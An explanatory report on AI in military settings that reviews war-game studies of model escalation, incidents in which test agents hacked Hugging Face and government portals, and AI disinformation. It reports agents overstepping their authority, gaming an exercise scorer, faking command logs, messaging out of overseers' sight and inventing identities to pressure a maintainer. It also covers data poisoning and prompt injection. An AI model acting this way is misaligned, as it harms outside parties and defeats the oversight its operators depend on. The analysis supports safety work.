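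Max Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. National security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams of players in the same scenario. The experts and the models agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated team did.

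Payne's games use newer models and reveal more about each decision. The models could remember an opponent's broken promises, and they produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. The newer models still escalate. But Payne had no human players, so his games can't show whether experts would have behaved better under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues' older experiment is more useful for that comparison.

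Researchers can also remove the opponent and ask a model for the same decision many times, changing one detail at a time. *The Prompt War* (2025) does this for a decision on military intervention, varying seven factors, including the probability of victory and whether the invading country would lose at most 1,000 soldiers or at least 10,000. The paper presents this method as a response to long games between AI players, which produce patterns too complex for researchers to isolate simple causes. This is a fair criticism of Payne's tournament. But a model answering one question faces no enemy who might bluff or retaliate.

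The language of the question may also affect a model's answers. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models give answers friendlier to a government when the question is in the language of a country that tightly controls the press. Although that research did not concern military strategy, it gives a reason to repeat an English-language war game in Russian or Mandarin before drawing general conclusions about a model.

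### How people respond to the advice

An officer may reject an escalatory recommendation. The previous section described automation bias, but people can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, posted the abstract of an experiment that found strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The experiment is probably *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting.

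Military training may also help people judge when to trust an algorithm. In a target-identification test much like Horowitz and Kahn's, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did this better than a demographically similar sample of the public. This is mildly reassuring, though cadets have little experience of command.

The abstract that Schneier posted adds that explanations of the system's advice reduced aversion and made people evaluate it more thoughtfully. This is useful if the advice is sound, but a language model can also write a calm explanation for an extreme act. When GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war, it described its choice as "controlled" and limited to military targets. A tired officer might find that wording more reassuring than a bare recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

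### A drone attack in the Baltic

People may also react to an enemy's AI. In early 2023 the think tank CSIS studied this in crisis simulations, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI.

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, worked with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist on a related question. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a closed workshop where policy experts and scholars discussed a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. Participants were asked to rank seven possible responses by how escalatory each seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes,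 cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwaves) came next. Participants saw economic sanctions as a medium-term tool.

The last option was a nuclear weapon that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The experts considered it the least likely and most escalatory response, and they agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Their reasons included the taboo against nuclear use and the increased risk of larger nuclear strikes. Payne's models treated tactical nuclear weapons much more casually, but they were trying to win a game that rewarded using them. The experts at the workshop were asked to discuss options, and none of them would lose territory by being cautious.

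Kunertova concludes that using AI doesn't by itself make an attack more escalatory, and that the target, physical damage and casualties matter more. Experts at the workshop thought enemy troops nearby would be more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. This seems sensible, since a government would care more about damage to a power station than about the software in the drone that hit it. But the workshop was a discussion of one attack, and no second group considered the same damage from ordinary missiles. It is evidence of what informed people expect, which may differ from what a cabinet would do.

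The finding is compatible with Payne's because it concerns how people react to an attack made with AI, while his concerns the moves that AI players choose. Kunertova also thinks AI can contribute to inadvertent escalation, because its speed leaves leaders less time and its opacity makes it harder to tell a malfunction from enemy interference. So AI could make a war more likely through the mistakes people make with it, even if putting it in a weapon provokes nobody.

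### From a game to a war

The models in these games were playing assigned roles. Payne told whichever model led Beta that its leader was unpredictable and dramatic, so Gemini's remark about using unpredictability as a tool partly reflects that instruction. He replies that each model played both countries and kept its characteristic behaviour when it changed sides. This addresses the concern about differences between the Alpha and Beta roles, but it doesn't show that a model would behave the same way without a Cold War leader to imitate.

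Models may also repeat history when they appear to be reasoning about a new situation. In a set of Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the simulated world. A model in an invented nuclear crisis could similarly be drawing on Cold War texts. This habit is a serious defect when the model is used to forecast what governments will do. It also matters to a ministry that plans to use the model as an adviser, because it could affect the model's advice in a real crisis.

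Nobody in a war game suffers the real consequences of a bad decision. Payne suggests that the nuclear taboo depends partly on fear and on images such as those of Hiroshima, which may not restrain a model. Human players don't face real missiles either, and League and Dawson think games give people an unrealistic bias towards action. Lamparth and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing humans and models in the same game, under the same artificial conditions. Such a comparison can show that a model is more aggressive than experts, but not how often either would start a war. Great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so results at the highest levels of escalation can't be calibrated against real events.

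AI models won't command nuclear forces. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he adds that AI systems already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and he expects this to increase. League and Dawson also expect people and AI to make decisions together in future, and want war games to study what the AI recommends and how often people accept it.

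War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people still select the targets. In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable, compared with 48% of the plans that human planners made in about 19 minutes. However, the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the task was to plan within limits such as fuel. It did not require judging an enemy's intentions, as a crisis would.

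In experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain information over long periods, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Better software around a model can fix some of these problems, for example by passing arithmetic to a calculator, but it won't necessarily change which options the model tends to choose.

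That preference could influence even a commander who keeps full authority. Suppose a staff tool gives a general four options in a crisis and, like the models in Payne's games, never includes a concession. The general can reject all four, but then has to think of a concession without help, perhaps in minutes. To measure the effect, researchers could give two groups of officers the same crisis, one with options from a model and the other with options from a human staff, and count how often each group chooses to de-escalate.

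## Have AI agents already acted outside their authority?

Yes, AI agents acted outside their authority several times in 2026, though no public account places one of these agents inside a weapon or a military command network. Unlike the models in the war games, which could only choose moves in an invented crisis, these agents worked on real computers, and some broke into systems belonging to a company and a government. In every case that investigators have traced to a particular developer's model, someone was training or testing the model at the time.

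### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems that Hugging Face, an American company, uses to host AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. It had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

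The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software, then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They gained administrator-level control of one cluster of Hugging Face's computers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems, and on 20 July they found that credentials in those agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

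OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in the software service, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff traced the activity and advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the service crashed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew of and let the tests resume on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new way to exchange messages, and they were soon back on the internet.

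The alarms worked at least some of the time, but the staff who responded to them repaired the software and started running the same kind of agent again. OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

### What the agents were after

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

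The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

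OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that the agents were looking for material and solutions to help with the exercises. Hugging Face, the victim, has a similar reading. An employee who worked on its analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". None of these accounts infers hostility to Hugging Face, let alone to a state. That is little reassurance, because the agents broke in without being hostile. According to METR, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the group's effort to cheat.

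The finding about motive is good evidence but not conclusive. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact the report, though METR says the report notes any withheld information that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not question the main model. They also had to use AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, because there were more than a thousand transcripts, each extremely long.

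In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. METR saw only small trials of this, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. A defence ministry investigator would still have to ask whether an agent could have altered its own log.

### Government websites

On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was looking for figures, and the portal refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

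Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. That seems right as far as the data goes, but the test file means that the agent could also write to a government server.

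Early official reassurance was also a little too broad. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later reconstruction, the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

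OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

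The American cases are less serious. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents took public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and from the Census Bureau. The Census agent used login details it had found exposed online, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. OpenAI concedes that this should not have happened but denies that any of the incidents was a breach, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports. That is a reasonable description of the SEC incidents, but using somebody else's login is unauthorised even if the data behind it is public.

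Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found another attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The crude attempt failed, and OpenAI was still investigating it in late September. Transluce also found suspicious activity involving Navy and Justice Department websites but could not show that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so the Navy finding does not establish that AI attacked the US military.

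OpenAI notified the American agencies weeks or months after the summer's events, but nobody has published the dates needed to calculate each delay. Outsiders found some of the activity first. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that point to more than ten undisclosed websites agents had used to communicate. This use of the sites did not amount to hacking.

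By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. That number is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, since the company's review covered billions of training and test runs. OpenAI warns that its published examples don't show how often such incidents happen, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au accesat site-uri ale guvernului american*.

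### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

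AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access, so the agents did not escape from anything. It had also not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable by the permitted route, which may have pushed the agents towards others. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say whether, or when, an agent recognised that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

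Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Nine out of 43 therefore can't be treated as Mythos 5's failure rate.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. That was far quicker than OpenAI's response to its own agents, but AISI admits that it discovered the activity through general network monitoring and was not monitoring the test itself.

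OpenAI has described a different kind of error at Irregular, a company that tests its models. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The invented target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and the test reached the real site. The mistake was made by humans, and the models were following their instructions. Armed forces also run exercises against invented targets, so they could make the same mistake.

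### From a test system to a military network

A defence ministry could reasonably rely on the safeguards in finished products for software that drafts memos. OpenAI believes the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But military cyber units have little use for a model that refuses to attack computers, so they may well ask developers to remove the refusals, as the testers did.

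AI models are also gaining more access to sensitive military systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, write that models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that agents that staff create through GenAI.mil may handle its most sensitive unclassified data. They want the US government to treat such models as it treats employees who might leak information or commit sabotage, because most of its insider-risk rules refer to "a person". They are right about this gap in the rules, but their claim that the risk from an AI model is "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider goes too far, since a ministry can copy, test and switch off a model but not an employee. They acknowledge that bad behaviour in staged tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

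Suppose an AI agent on a military logistics network has to find spare parts for a squadron. An ally's supply database refuses its request, so the agent gets in with a password from an old email. The ally's security staff see an intrusion from a foreign military address and may take it for espionage. Several things would have to go wrong for this to happen, and no weapon would be involved. The agent would do roughly the same harm as the Medicare agent, but between two militaries.

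The agent would need a network connection to the ally's database. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, and that separation would have stopped the Medicare agent. It does less to protect systems that share a network with the agent. The Hugging Face case shows how a service that many agents use can become a way out. The remedy is to block every connection by default and open only those a task requires. AISI now expects its testers to justify internet access each time. After the attack, OpenAI initially cut all outbound connections from the affected research environment and removed the shared software service. A ministry should be particularly careful with tools such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, which connect agents to operational systems.

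A military agent would also need a working password to act outside its authority. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credentials for the software service, and the agents found others on the internet. A military agent should have its own login, which gives access only to what the task needs and expires when the task ends. If it inherits the permissions of the officer who created it, it can reach everything that officer can. Old passwords in emails and shared folders also become more dangerous, because an agent can search all those emails and folders.

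Finally, the agent would need to keep going after being blocked, with nobody watching. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying. Customers pay for this persistence in an agent that works overnight. It is most dangerous when the task is impossible, as many were in ExploitGym. Sensible limits are a cap on running time and a rule that pauses the task when the agent is repeatedly blocked, until a person has reviewed it.

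A person or an automated system also has to monitor the agent while it works. OpenAI had not monitored every training and testing job in which models used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company has since extended automated checks that pass suspicious activity to a more thorough AI reviewer. People can't read this volume of text, so there may be no alternative to AI reviewers. But METR had trouble with unreliable ones, which is a reason not to depend on them alone, and OpenAI itself advises using several independent controls because any one may fail.

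An agent would need access to a system that controls weapons or machinery to do physical damage. None of the agents in these incidents had such access, and ministries can withhold it from agents that don't need it.

### Who has to be told, and when

The Medicare case shows what a duty to report could achieve. The days below are calculated from the dates in the tabled documents and in OpenAI's account of the breach.

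| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August: OpenAI records the breach by the end of this period | Up to 55 days | Monitoring by OpenAI or by the portal's operator |
| 12 August to 10 September: OpenAI knows but does not tell Australia | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September: the news travels from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A contact point with staff at all hours, and a duty to pass the report on |

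A reporting law would not have shortened the longest delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but it could have removed most of the second delay. Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he now thinks it is better to report with partial information. Defence should do the same, because another government may be deciding how to respond to an intrusion. The reporting period should therefore start when staff suspect an incident. If it starts only when they confirm one, they can delay the report by continuing to investigate.

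The third delay was on Australia's side. OpenAI had emailed an address the agency uses for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, learned of it on 15 September.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and that OpenAI supports the idea. Under its existing voluntary scheme, the company will publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The scheme's weakness is that OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Still, the company's practice seems to have improved. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing an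 alarm now goes off when a model in testing uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. Defence ministries need such investigators even more than companies do. Hugging Face could announce that someone had broken into its systems, and Transluce could find traces of agents on the open web, but outsiders can do neither on a classified network. Unless cleared investigators from outside the unit can see the logs, only the people who were responsible for supervising an agent will be able to report its misconduct.

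## How could AI systems spread disinformation about defence?

In most known cases of AI disinformation, people choose the lie and use AI to produce and spread it. An enemy can also corrupt the data that a military's own AI consults, so that the AI passes false information to a commander. Leong's "alliance of AI machines" would require AI systems that run deceptive campaigns on their own initiative, and there is very little evidence for that. In one of AISI's test runs, however, an agent invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer without being asked to deceive anyone.

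### A thousand fake accounts in Malaysia

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian voters, which its operators built with Anthropic's Claude models. They loaded it with census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies on issues of race, religion and royalty. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, each of which behaved like an ordinary user's account for a while before the operators used it. A dashboard let them set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account.

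The platform also ran an invented news outlet, Malaysia Pulse. Its software copied genuine Malaysian news reports, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under made-up bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without saying where they came from. The operators used Claude to write fake intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil society groups. Claude refused some of this work, once after identifying a dossier as political defamation, but the operators softened their wording and carried on.

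Nobody has publicly established who paid for the operation. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters in* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name a customer, give dates or show a link to a particular election or the prime minister's office.

Anthropic traced the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* reports that the Turkish company denies involvement, as does Malaysia's communications regulator, from which the operators had sought a contract, apparently without success. But the Turkish denial may have come from a different company. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* (2026) quotes a statement from Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, which also uses the initials BBS and says it shares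 only a similar name with the web domain in Anthropic's report. If that is right, that denial has no bearing on Anthropic's evidence.

The Malaysian platform focused on party politics, and Anthropic describes no activity there concerning the armed forces. The same accounts and website could have spread a rumour about a naval base as easily. Two of Anthropic's other cases are closer to defence. In one, a network of about 70 fake news sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, including its tensions with Rwanda, and most of them favoured the Congolese government. In the other, during the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian operation attributed false claims to three American research institutions, CSIS, Brookings and RAND, to make the claims more credible.

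### A fake video of a real strike

Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, during its 12-day war with Iran. While the attack was apparently still going on, an X account posted a video of an explosion at the prison gate, and news outlets shared it as genuine. In October, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that the video was AI-generated. It traced the account to a network of more than 50 fake accounts, which also urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.

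Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or one of its contractors. The evidence was circumstantial, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise, because someone seems to have prepared the video before the public knew that Israel would attack the prison.

The fake video of the strike on Evin prison was harder to catch because Israel really had bombed the prison, and a journalist who checked would have confirmed that. The video misrepresented where the explosion was and how much damage it did, and anyone who believed it might have walked into an area under attack.

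Fakes also circulated after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future* reports that AI images of a burning US aircraft carrier, the Abraham Lincoln, drew millions of views before US Central Command had drafted a denial. The article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the timing. In SC Media's *'The Flip'*, Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, cites a count of 37,000 AI-made or manipulated items in the first week of the escalation, with 145 million views. The count comes from Cyabra, which O'Brien advises and which sells tools for finding such material, so an independent count would be more convincing.

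### Corrupting what the software reads

Armies fed false information to enemy intelligence long before AI. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening. Software could have transcribed every word of the call correctly and still given its users a false picture.

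Data poisoning does this to an AI system. Suppose an army wants its enemy to believe that an air-defence battery has moved to a certain port. It could proceed as follows:

1. It works out which public sources the enemy's software collects, such as local news sites and social media.
2. It publishes several false reports there, using the words an analyst would search for, such as the port's name and the type of missile.
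3. The enemy's software collects the reports and stores them alongside satellite images and intercepted messages.
4. An analyst asks where the battery is, and the software retrieves the planted reports because they match the question closely.
5. A language model turns them into an answer, which the analyst may read without opening the sources.

An army could spread disinformation about defence without breaking into a military network. One way would be to try to plant it in the text a developer uses to train a model. The developer might filter it out, and the attacker would have to wait for the next model, but if the attack worked, the fault could affect every user and would be hard to remove.

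In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco and Bresnick (2026) expect militaries to attack bases and ships, but also the data that AI decision-support systems rely on. Taking in more data makes these systems more useful but also more exposed. They worry about combining secret intelligence with commercial and public information, because outsiders can add to or alter the public part. They also warn that the damage may spread. For example, a navy that falsifies ship-tracking signals to fool a targeting system could also mislead merchant ships that use the signals to avoid collisions.

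The opening passage reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the false report about the Chinese ship as its example, but no public account suggests that anyone planted that error.

Researchers have measured how little corrupted training data an attacker needs to alter a model's output, though not on military systems. AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic trained models of several sizes on text that included a few poisoned documents, each containing the trigger word "sudo" followed by gibberish. After training on 250 of these documents, the models produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 100 documents did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet the attack required about the same number of poisoned documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the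 training text.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says this works on a language model "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than today's leading models are thought to have. Producing gibberish is also a simple fault, and an attacker who wants a model to misidentify one type of missile but otherwise behave normally might need many more documents.

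*PoisonedRAG* (2024), an experiment on data that a model looks up, is more relevant to the example of the port. Wei Zou and colleagues added false texts to databases containing millions of documents. With five texts per targeted question, they got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They knew the questions in advance, which an enemy would have to guess. But military questions can be predictable, since any navy would ask where the other side's submarines are.

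A planted document can also contain instructions for the AI, a method known as indirect prompt injection. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account after reading such a document. A decision-support system that can only write summaries would do less harm than an agent that can send files.

Kunertova seems right to argue that military AI's weaknesses are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that interference has more serious consequences once commanders depend on the software. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND study for the British Foreign Office, reports that researchers have paid little attention to how attacks on AI systems could threaten stability between states.

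Leaving out public data would be safer, but it would also exclude useful early reports. O'Brien recalls that after an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014, she learned the intersection where it happened and early casualty estimates from a Twitter feed while official channels still had nothing.

### How a false story confirms itself

One of the Russian cases in Anthropic's report amounts to deliberate circular reporting. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles for Russian state media. A network of other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed.

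AI can introduce disinformation into an intelligence report by treating copies of one false story as separate reports. Suppose a fake site claims that a NATO country is secretly moving missiles to its border, and ten other sites rewrite the story. A military's AI system collects all eleven articles as open-source intelligence and summarises them as "multiple local outlets report missile movements". An official who has read the summary tells a journalist that the government is concerned, and the fake site quotes the official. The system's next search finds a government statement that seems to support the original claim.

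Chatbots can repeat planted stories. GIS Reports' *The geopolitical costs of AI* mentions a study in which 35% of AI answers contained falsehoods. The figure matches an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims already circulating. Some of its questions assumed the claim was true or tried to get the chatbot to spread it, so 35% isn't the error rate for ordinary questions.

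Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less repetition in a 2025 study of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that some researchers suspect of trying to influence chatbots. Only 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites when there was little reliable material on a subject. These findings are less reassuring for defence than for general news, because there may be almost no reliable public information about an obscure base or the first hour after a strike.

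Analysts can avoid treating copies of one story as independent reports by counting original sources instead of articles. But Malaysia Pulse had its stories rewritten several times, so software that looks for matching sentences might still count the copies as independent. Publication times can help identify copies. The sites in the Congo network exposed themselves by publishing nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

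### Deception that nobody ordered

Most of the evidence that AI agents deceive people without being told to comes from tests. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to make money. It received an insider tip and often traded on it, although management had forbidden this. It then usually hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. The researchers had designed the situation to tempt it, and the model is very old. AISI's agent is newer and dealt with real people, but that was a single case of deception over one piece of code.

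Nobody has publicly documented a coordinated disinformation campaign that an AI system started by itself. A man in Bangladesh ran one of the most automated operations in Anthropic's report. His program requested batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions, and a second program queued the resulting videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. Anthropic says the operation ran with minimal human oversight, but a person had chosen the party to support and the voters to deceive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the people behind such campaigns typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

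This evidence may not reveal campaigns started by AI agents, because investigators identify operations partly by the companies and people behind them. They might assume that someone had ordered such a campaign. OpenAI's agents used other people's websites to communicate before outsiders noticed, but they were sharing notes about a test, which is very different from persuading a foreign public to support a war.

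An agent would have a more obvious reason to mislead its own headquarters. Suppose an agent must keep 90% of a squadron's aircraft ready to fly and also writes the weekly readiness report. To meet the target, it might record repairs as complete when mechanics have only scheduled them. If its records show that it had information that the repairs were unfinished, the false figure would suggest deception rather than an ordinary fabricated output. A commander relying on the report could send a squadron to war with fewer working aircraft than expected, so someone other than the agent should count the aircraft that are ready.

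### Being seen and being believed

A large operation may have little effect. Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian material reached real communities. The operators' dashboard showed millions of views and likes, but the platform's own tools produced those figures and Anthropic could not verify them. Anthropic could match some of the Russian state media items to published posts, including one on Telegram that had about 2,000 views.

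AI can persuade people who engage with it. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers from AISI and Oxford compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people can say they have changed their minds without acting on it.

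An earlier study by Hackenburg and another team tested what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in Britain. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An operator who wants only to persuade people about defence may therefore spread falsehoods without choosing each one. However, the participants had agreed to a conversation, so the effect may be smaller for a fake account's posts, which most people scroll past.

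No public account shows that a synthetic image or video changed a military order in Ukraine or Iran. The most direct attempt came in March 2022, when hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site. In it he appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and Zelensky responded with his own video the same day. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

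In December 2016 a website published an invented Israeli threat to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry said the threat was fictitious, and nothing more came of it. Asif seems to have believed an ordinary fake article made without modern AI, so deceiving a minister may not require a perfect fake video.

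Fakes can also make people doubt what is true. John Twomey and colleagues (2023) studied 4,869 tweets about deepfakes (synthetic media that imitate real people) from the first seven months of 2022, most of which fell during the war in Ukraine. In much of the misinformation they found, people called real footage fake. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them. According to The Cipher Brief, Benjamin Netanyahu faced a similar rumour in 2026 and posted live video of his hands to prove he was alive.

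Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and raises the chances of a large conflict, as Tucker (2026) reported on 21 August in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, Bradley said that AI had helped his forces rescue the pilot of a downed F-15 in April but could also cast doubt on any data. AI pranks had already targeted his own headquarters, and he expects hostile agents to try to alter information inside military databases. The pranks are evidence that people can reach a headquarters with fakes, but not evidence of how likely a larger war is, so that part of his warning remains a forecast.

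### Checking files, voices and orders

A camera can attach a signed record to each photograph. It computes a short code from the image, adds details such as the time, and signs the record with a secret key. If anyone changes the image, the code no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each legitimate change. The US National Security Agency and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts support Content Credentials, the best-known standard for this.

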